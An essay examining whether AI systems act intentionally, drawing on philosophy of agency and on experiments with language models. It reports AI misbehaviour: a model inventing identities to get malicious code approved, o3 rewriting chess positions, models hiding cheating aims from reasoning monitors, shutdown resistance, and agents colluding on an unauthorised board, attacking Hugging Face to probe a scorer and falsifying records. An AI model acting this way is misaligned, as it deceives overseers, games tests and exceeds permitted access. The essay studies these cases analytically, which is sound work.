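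### Explanations we can't do without

*Can AI systems have free will?* (List, 2025) offers a test that does apply to particular outputs. A system controls an action if one of its goals or beliefs made the difference. This means that the system wouldn't have acted as it did without it, and would have done the same in similar circumstances as long as it had that goal or belief. We could give the booking agent a different task, or move the eye test to another day, and see whether it leaves the eye test alone. We could also reword the request and see whether it still cancels a clashing appointment.

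List thinks free will requires this kind of control, together with intentional agency and alternatives to choose from. He argues that explaining behaviour by goals already assumes alternatives, since we ask why a self-driving car drove on instead of stopping. He doesn't try to show that any existing system has free will. He also holds that free will would belong to the whole system rather than the computer that runs it, just as it belongs to a person rather than a brain.

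Unlike Dennett, List thinks that if it is useful to explain a system's behaviour by ascribing beliefs and desires to it, this is only evidence that the system is an agent, much as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive. The evidence is strongest when we can't explain the behaviour adequately in any other way. He answers the objection that a machine is just an algorithm by arguing that we can also describe a person as a mass of neurons, and it can still be true that she voted for a party because she liked its policies.

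But an explanation may seem indispensable only because we find it so natural. Millière and Buckner report that Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever treat what comes naturally as evidence. People consistently say that language models answer questions, and mean it literally. Cappelen and Dever think this gives us good initial grounds for believing that the models do answer, and that they have the beliefs and intentions answering requires. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, reply that people also read understanding into ELIZA, a very simple early chatbot, and that better conversation may only strengthen the illusion. They add that a verb such as "says" can itself suggest an intentional speaker. List's argument is less vulnerable to this objection, because he asks which explanation is better, not which is more natural. Under Bennett's rule,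 likewise, we shouldn't mention the agent's goals if "cancel whatever clashes" predicted everything it did.

### What an action requires

Some of these philosophers require an agent to have a living body, or at least a body that maintains itself. All animals have such a body, but a company has only the bodies of its members. Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, recounts Peter French's argument that a company can still act, because its rules and chain of command combine many people's decisions into one that is the company's own. Manuel Velasquez objected that a company's actions always originate in its members. This objection is harder to make about the cancellation of the eye test, because no employee of the agent's makers decided on it.

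Requiring a system to have a stake of its own is weaker than requiring it to maintain itself. Animals and companies both meet the weaker requirement, since animals can starve and companies can go bankrupt. But if a stake were enough, engineers could supply one by deleting every copy of an agent that failed its task, and it would be odd if that turned the agent's outputs into actions. Barandiaran and Almendros would say that this stake comes from outside. That answer makes sense, but it brings back the requirement that the system maintain itself.

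Velasquez also held that only conscious minds have intentions in the full sense. This would exclude companies, and would leave us unsure about spiders and perhaps rats. Dung assumes that intentional agency doesn't need consciousness, though he calls the question open. Researchers can find out whether a rat is pressing a lever to get sugar without settling whether it is conscious, which is a good reason to leave consciousness out of the test, though it doesn't prove that unconscious systems can intend things.

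Critics also point out that a model's answers change with the wording of the prompt, so it may have no stable goals. But complete stability is too strict a requirement, since it would rule out rats, which may keep working for sugar that has made them ill, and companies whose departments work against each other. Hurley's idea of islands of rationality suggests a more reasonable requirement, that goals be stable within a limited context. If each session is a separate agent, as Frankish allows, different answers in different sessions are no more of a problem than disagreements between people. It would be more serious if an agent lost track of its goal within a session, for example by forgetting the dentist halfway through the booking.

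Butlin and List mainly require a control structure in which what the system does depends on what it would achieve. Rats can meet this requirement, and so can a company if its decisions respond to information about their results, but AlexNet doesn't. The requirement fits the familiar cases best, but by this standard some game-playing programs are also minimal agents. Anyone who finds that absurd can add a condition, but needs to check that it doesn't exclude rats as well.

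### Acting and being to blame

None of this settles who is morally responsible. Keshet's argument is really about responsibility, and his conditions are more plausible for that than for intentional action. To be blamed, a person should be able to see what she did as her own and answer for it. A toddler can throw a cup on purpose without being able to do that. People can also be to blame without having intended anything, like the neighbour who forgot to water the plants. So saying that the booking agent cancelled the eye test intentionally wouldn't excuse its makers, and Keshet holds that responsibility stays with designers, users and institutions.

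The law also distinguishes legal status from moral agency. Fourie points out that children have legal rights but generally can't make contracts, and that a company can be sued whether or not it is a moral agent. He cites a report by the UK's AI Security Institute that Anthropic's Mythos 5, during a cybersecurity test, invented several identities to try to get a software maintainer to approve malicious code. He also says that OpenAI and Anthropic have reported unauthorised actions by AI systems, and that nobody has attributed these actions to a particular agent, whether a company or a developer. We may need to ask what such a system was trying to achieve in order to explain what it did, but we may not need to ask this to decide who should pay for the damage, just as a court can hold a dog's owner liable without asking whether the dog meant to bite.

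## What experiments on language models show about intention

If the booking agent cancelled the eye test only to make room for the dentist, it should not cancel the eye test when the dentist's appointment is already certain. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) bases a definition of intention on this idea. An experimenter can apply the definition to a machine without first deciding whether the machine is alive or conscious.

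### Making the outcome certain

Roughly, an agent intends an outcome when it would have no reason to act as it does if that outcome were going to happen anyway. Suppose a delivery robot is deciding whether to ring a doorbell. Ringing loses it 1 point, but would make a resident open the door, which is worth 5 points, and wake the dog, which is worth 0.

| | Ring | Don't ring |
|---|---|---|
| As things are | 5 − 1 = 4 | 0 |
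| The door will open anyway | 5 − 1 = 4 | 5 |
| The dog will wake anyway | 5 − 1 = 4 | 0 |

The robot rang in order to get the door opened, because it would do better not to ring if the door were going to open anyway. Waking the dog was a side effect, since ringing would still be the better choice even if the dog were going to wake anyway.

Ward and colleagues give the example of a man who burns down his garage for the insurance money and also destroys a woman's car. He knew the car would burn, but he would have lit the fire even if the car was going to be destroyed anyway, so he didn't intend its destruction. Anscombe reached a similar verdict on the man at the pump who knew about the poison but was only doing his job.

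People often act for several reasons at once, so the definition considers outcomes in groups. Suppose a woman gives to charity to help people, to impress her friends and to reduce her tax. Each benefit is worth 3 to her and the donation costs 5, so giving scores 9 − 5 = 4. If one benefit were guaranteed whether or not she gave, keeping the money would score 3, and she would still give. If two were guaranteed, keeping it would score 6, and she wouldn't give. Guaranteeing any two benefits would change her mind, but guaranteeing only one would not, so she intends all three. She also gets the charity's newsletter, but she doesn't intend that, because adding it to a pair makes no difference.

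This definition doesn't fully meet Davidson's challenge. If either mercy or the wish to be rid of Charles would have been enough on its own to make his poisoner act, the definition counts both aims as intended, even if only one of them moved him. The definition also starts from a decision, so we can use it to tell what an action was for, but not whether something was an action. The climber whose hands loosened never decided to let go, so the definition doesn't apply to that case.

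Nobody can read a machine's beliefs and scores directly, so Ward and colleagues add a version of their definition of intention that relies on behaviour. The experimenter guarantees the outcome and checks whether the system acts differently. Ward and colleagues prove that the two versions agree if the system always chooses the best available action, whatever the experimenter changes, and switches actions only when it gains by doing so.

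They first apply this to programs that play CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to collect a coin. One program had practised only on levels where the coin was at the far right. It learned to run to the right, and it kept running to the end of the level even when researchers put the coin directly in front of it, so it was evidently not running to get the coin. Another program, which had practised with coins in many places, did change its route. Researchers could not have told from the first program's training record which goal it had, because the coin had always been at the end of the level.

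Ward and colleagues then tested GPT-4. When a user said he might be having a heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told him to call for help and not to treat himself. When the same message added that an ambulance was coming, GPT-4 told him to chew an aspirin unless he was allergic. By their test, it had intended to get him medical attention. In another exchange, they instructed GPT-4 to make the user say "banana". It hinted at a long yellow fruit, and stopped hinting if the user had already mentioned a banana, but not if he had mentioned an apple.

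The banana test is better, because the comparison with the apple shows that only the right fruit would do. In the other test, a message that mentions an ambulance may simply have a different standard answer. Both tests are demonstrations rather than measurements, and Ward and colleagues acknowledge that a model's reply can depend on small details of the prompt.

A thermostat raises a harder problem, since it too leaves the heating off if sunshine has already warmed the room. Ward and colleagues can reply that they require a change in the system's policy, the rule that connects its situation to what it does, and that the thermostat's rule stays the same. But GPT-4's network also stays the same when someone adds a sentence to the prompt, and Ward and colleagues admit that it is unclear how far the idea of a policy applies to language models.

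The test can also give a strange result. GPT-4 translated some French instructions for making an explosive, but refused once the user added that he already knew how to make it. Taken literally, this result means that GPT-4 had translated them in order to teach him. Ward and colleagues suggest that it may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive. Alternatively, naming it may have made GPT-4 give more weight to avoiding harm and less to being helpful. An experimenter can put a rat off sugar while it is away from the lever, but to tell GPT-4 that an outcome is certain, she has to change the text it is answering, and her words may have other effects.

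### A rhyme chosen in advance

Researchers can avoid this problem by leaving the prompt alone and changing the network's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues used this method on Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku while it wrote rhyming couplets (*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, 2025).

In Anthropic's example, a man sees a carrot and has to "grab it", and the next line compares his hunger to that of a starving rabbit. The network already represented possible rhymes, including "rabbit", at the break between the lines, although the researchers had guessed that the model wrote word by word without much forethought. When they suppressed "rabbit" there, the model wrote a line that ended in "habit". When they inserted "green", it wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and no longer rhymed. The same kind of change elsewhere in the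 text had no effect.

Libet recorded brain activity without changing it, so his experiment lacked this kind of evidence. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, a state representing the end of a line occurs before the model writes the line and helps determine how it ends, which is much of what a causal theorist means by an intention.

It is less clear that the state guides the words in between, as Frankfurt would require. A model could represent "rabbit" early but use it only at the end of the line. *(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* therefore proposes a stricter standard, on which a model plans a word only if its representation of that word helps to cause both the word itself and something earlier that prepares for it. Some models meet this standard in simple cases, such as when representing "accountant" in advance makes them write "an" rather than "a". In couplets, models often identify a rhyme early,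 but even large ones seldom plan far ahead.

Other follow-up studies also had mixed results. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui tested models of many sizes from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. In all three families, a simple statistical method could predict the coming rhyme from the activations at the end of the first line, and it worked better on larger models. But when they replaced those activations to test whether the models relied on them, they found that only Gemma-3-27B did. *What's the plan?* reports that shifting the activations in a chosen direction can change the rhyme in many models.

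These two results may be compatible. A strong intervention shows that a model can use information about a rhyme at that point, but not that it normally does. Ma and Rui's result matters more for intention, because a state can carry information about what someone will do without causing him to do it. We can tell from a man's packed suitcase that he is leaving, for example, but the suitcase isn't why he leaves.

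Researchers could test for guidance more directly by forcing an awkward word into the middle of the line and seeing whether the model adjusted the rest of the line to reach "rabbit", much as Tolman tested rats with barriers. Even a model that passed would have shown a plan lasting only one line, far shorter than the months a person plans ahead when booking a dentist's appointment in March for June.

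### A word put in the model's mouth

Anscombe would also want to know whether the model could say what it was doing. Asking it is not enough, because it has learned from many people's descriptions of their own minds and could produce a convincing one that matched nothing happening inside it. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, which first appeared in October 2025, Lindsey (2026) avoids this problem by changing a model's activations and checking whether its answers about itself change too.

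In one of his experiments, Lindsey showed a model a sentence and asked what word came to mind. Before the model could answer, he filled in an unrelated word, such as "bread", as its answer. He then asked whether the model had meant to say that or had said it by accident. Models usually answered, correctly, that it was an accident.

Lindsey then repeated the exchange, but inserted the pattern of activity that stands for bread into the model's activations from when it was processing the sentence, before "bread" appeared. He had found this pattern by recording the model's activity when someone asked it about bread and subtracting its average activity for other words. Claude Opus 4.1 now responded that it had meant to say "bread", and gave an invented reason why the word had come to mind.

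He tried this with fifty pairs of sentences and words. Inserting the matching concept made Opus 4.1 disown the word less often than inserting an unrelated one did. Inserting it after the word had appeared had no similar effect. The results were clearest in Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, and weaker in other Claude models.

In a separate test, Lindsey told models that he might insert a thought and asked whether they noticed one. At the best settings, Opus 4.1 noticed and named the concept on about 20 per cent of trials. When he inserted nothing, none of the models that Anthropic had released claimed to notice anything in 100 trials. When he asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without mentioning insertions, just two of 50 replies suggested that it had noticed the concept. He stresses that the models still usually fail.

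The experiment with "bread" shows that the model's answers didn't depend only on the conversation, since the same words led to different answers. Lindsey suggests that part of the network compares what the model said with what it had been about to say. If so, the model accepted "bread" as intended because the experimenter had inserted the word into its output and also changed the network's record of what it had been about to say, so that the two matched.

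That isn't practical knowledge in Anscombe's sense. The model's check comes after the word and does nothing to produce it, whereas the shopper's list is supposed to guide what he buys. The model's answer was also false, because Lindsey had supplied the word himself.

Inference describes the result better. Opus 4.1 accepted "bread" as intended when a matching thought came just before it. Wegner and Wheatley think people judge whether they intended their own actions in much the same way. The model's inference used information unavailable to someone reading the conversation, which also fits Carruthers's view of human self-knowledge.

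The model at first did better than most people in the choice blindness experiment, but an unrelated word is much easier to notice than a swap of one unfamiliar face for another. Once the model had accepted the word, it made up a reason much as those people did, although in one case it described its own explanation as bizarre and retracted it.

Another of Lindsey's experiments suggests caution about calling the inserted pattern an intention. He asked models to copy out a sentence, and write nothing else, while thinking about something unrelated, such as aquariums. In Opus 4.1, the concept became active as the model wrote but faded before the final stage of processing. So a concept can be active without the model being about to say it. In the "bread" experiment, Lindsey had asked for whatever word came to mind, which makes it hard to separate thinking of bread from intending to say "bread".

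Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, accepts that a model may represent and report its own states, but denies that its reports are commitments. He argues that being committed to a claim requires belonging to a practice in which others can challenge the claim and impose sanctions, and that no experiment on a model alone could show that it belongs to one. This is a reasonable account of what it takes to answer for a statement. It doesn't rule out intention unless we also deny that a rat, which nobody holds to account, can press a lever in order to get sugar.

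### Reasons given in writing

Many models now write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, but this reasoning does not always show why they gave that answer. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) describes research in which models were asked the same questions with and without a hint, such as an answer that a person had supposedly given. The hint often made a model switch to the hinted answer, but the model acknowledged relying on the hint in its written reasoning in only 20 to 30 per cent of cases.

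Comparing the versions of a question with and without the hint shows that the hint changed the model's answer, so reasoning that omits the hint gives at best part of the explanation. Davidson's poisoner could be wrong about his motive in the same way.

The omission alone doesn't show that models try to deceive the people monitoring them, though some researchers have taken it as a sign that they do. The hint may have been a cause of the answer without being a reason for it, like the face at the window that made a man knock over his cup. Summerfield and colleagues add that nobody knows how often we should expect written reasoning to leave out a hint by chance. They also mention a study that monitored models' reasoning to prevent cheating, in which the models seem to have learned to keep their aims out of their reasoning. That is more worrying, but training could produce it simply by rewarding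 reasoning that doesn't mention cheating.

Written reasoning can still be useful evidence. Ward and colleagues told GPT-4 that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", and asked it to write down its reasoning. GPT-4 wrote that it first needed to get the user to say "monkey", and it moved on to "banana" once he had. Its stated plan matched what it did when its circumstances changed. When stated reasoning and behaviour differ, as they did with the hints, the change in behaviour is better evidence of what influenced the model.

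### What went wrong with the apes

Summerfield and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute are mainly concerned with a broader mistake in research on whether AI systems "scheme", meaning covertly pursue goals their makers don't want. They compare this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes.

The chimpanzee Washoe learned 132 signs, and on first seeing a swan she signed "water bird". Her trainers took combinations like this as evidence that she could make up new expressions. The psychologist Herbert Terrace later recorded everything that another chimpanzee, Nim, signed with his trainers. He found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. One of Nim's longest "sentences", sixteen signs repeatedly asking for an orange, had almost no grammar.

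Summerfield and colleagues think that much of the research on scheming also relies on anecdotes, lacks proper controls, has no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and describes its results in exaggerated language. In one well-known story, GPT-4 hired a worker online and pretended to be blind so that the worker would solve a puzzle designed to keep out machines. People who repeat the story often leave out that a researcher suggested the website and did the browsing. In a study of chess, researchers counted unexpected moves as possible attempts to cheat, although a model might make such moves just because it plays badly. Summerfield and colleagues do accept the study's claim that another model, OpenAI's o3, tried to rewrite the board position in 74 per cent of its games.

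In many experiments where a model resists being shut down, researchers tell it both to finish a task at all costs and to let itself be switched off, and it sometimes carries on with the task. A useful control that has been proposed is to give a model equally contradictory instructions about which dessert to recommend. If it wavered just as much, the original result would show confusion about instructions rather than a wish to survive.

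This is good advice, but it doesn't remove intentions from the explanation. A model that follows one of two conflicting instructions still seems to have the goal of doing what it was told. Terrace similarly doubted that Nim was forming sentences, but thought Nim was signing to get food. In both cases the critics replace an ambitious aim with a more modest one, and Bennett's rule would support them as long as the modest aim predicts the behaviour equally well.

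Summerfield and colleagues also compare a model to an actor. Someone who convincingly plays a gangster need not want to hurt anyone, and we can't infer from his performance what he will do offstage. Freire and colleagues similarly warn that fluent language easily suggests a mind, an effect they call "linguistic pareidolia", after the tendency to see faces in clouds. They prefer to call systems that pursue the goals people set for them "agentic tools", a term that allows for goals without implying motives like ours.

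The comparison with an actor is a good reason not to infer a lasting desire from one performance, but it is less helpful for explaining the performance itself. An actor playing a gangster raises his prop gun because the scene requires it, and we won't understand the gesture unless we know what the scene is about. An actor who robs a real bank to stay in character still robs it intentionally.

### What the agents wanted to find out

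In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be working separately had exchanged messages on a board that OpenAI had not authorised. About 700 of them took part in the attack.

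Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake, and agents working on these looked for ways to get a passing score without doing the task. METR concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

This explanation depends on the agents' mistaken belief about the scorer. Within hours of setting up the board, they had a way of producing answers that would have passed. They didn't rely on it, because they believed the scorer would also check how they had reached each answer and reject any reached improperly. As METR understands it, OpenAI had not included this check. If we considered only the real scoring system, we would expect the agents to hand in their answers and stop. To explain why they went on, we have to mention how they believed the scorer worked, as with the man who pushes the locked door.

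Bennett would say that the agents' behaviour shows they had goals and information that could be false, which is also what the critics of behaviourism demanded. The behaviour doesn't show that an agent had a goal of its own beyond the task, since wanting to pass the test explains most of what METR describes. But some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others, so those agents can't have wanted only to pass their own tests.

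METR's account avoids some of the faults that Summerfield and colleagues found. Nobody had written a story to tempt the agents into attacking Hugging Face, and METR could examine more than 70,000 messages and files, along with about 1,300 records of what individual agents did and wrote while reasoning. But those records include the same kind of written reasoning that left out the hints. Agents had also falsified parts of about 7 per cent of the records, though only on a small scale. METR had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable, because there was so much material.

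A more direct test would be to run similar agents again, tell some of them truthfully how the scorer worked, and see whether those agents stopped trying to find out. That would apply Ward and colleagues' test to the aim METR describes, since the agents would already have the information they were seeking.

A behaviourist would look for an explanation in the agents' training. Perhaps it had rewarded passing scores however the agents got them, which made the agents more likely to look for ways round a test. The Decoder reports that METR itself wants investigations of AI misbehaviour to examine whether particular training runs reinforced it. Foxall's complaint about missing learning histories has less force here, because a developer can keep records of the training and could train another copy of a model without the suspect rewards.

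Training history alone might explain why the agents tended to look for shortcuts, but not why they investigated the scorer, since the same tendency could have led them to steal answers, hand in the ones they had, or give up. To explain the investigation, we also need to know what they were trying to find out and what they already believed. The history may matter more for preventing the next attack. Telling the agents the truth about this scorer would probably have removed their reason for investigating it, but they would still tend to look for ways round the next test.
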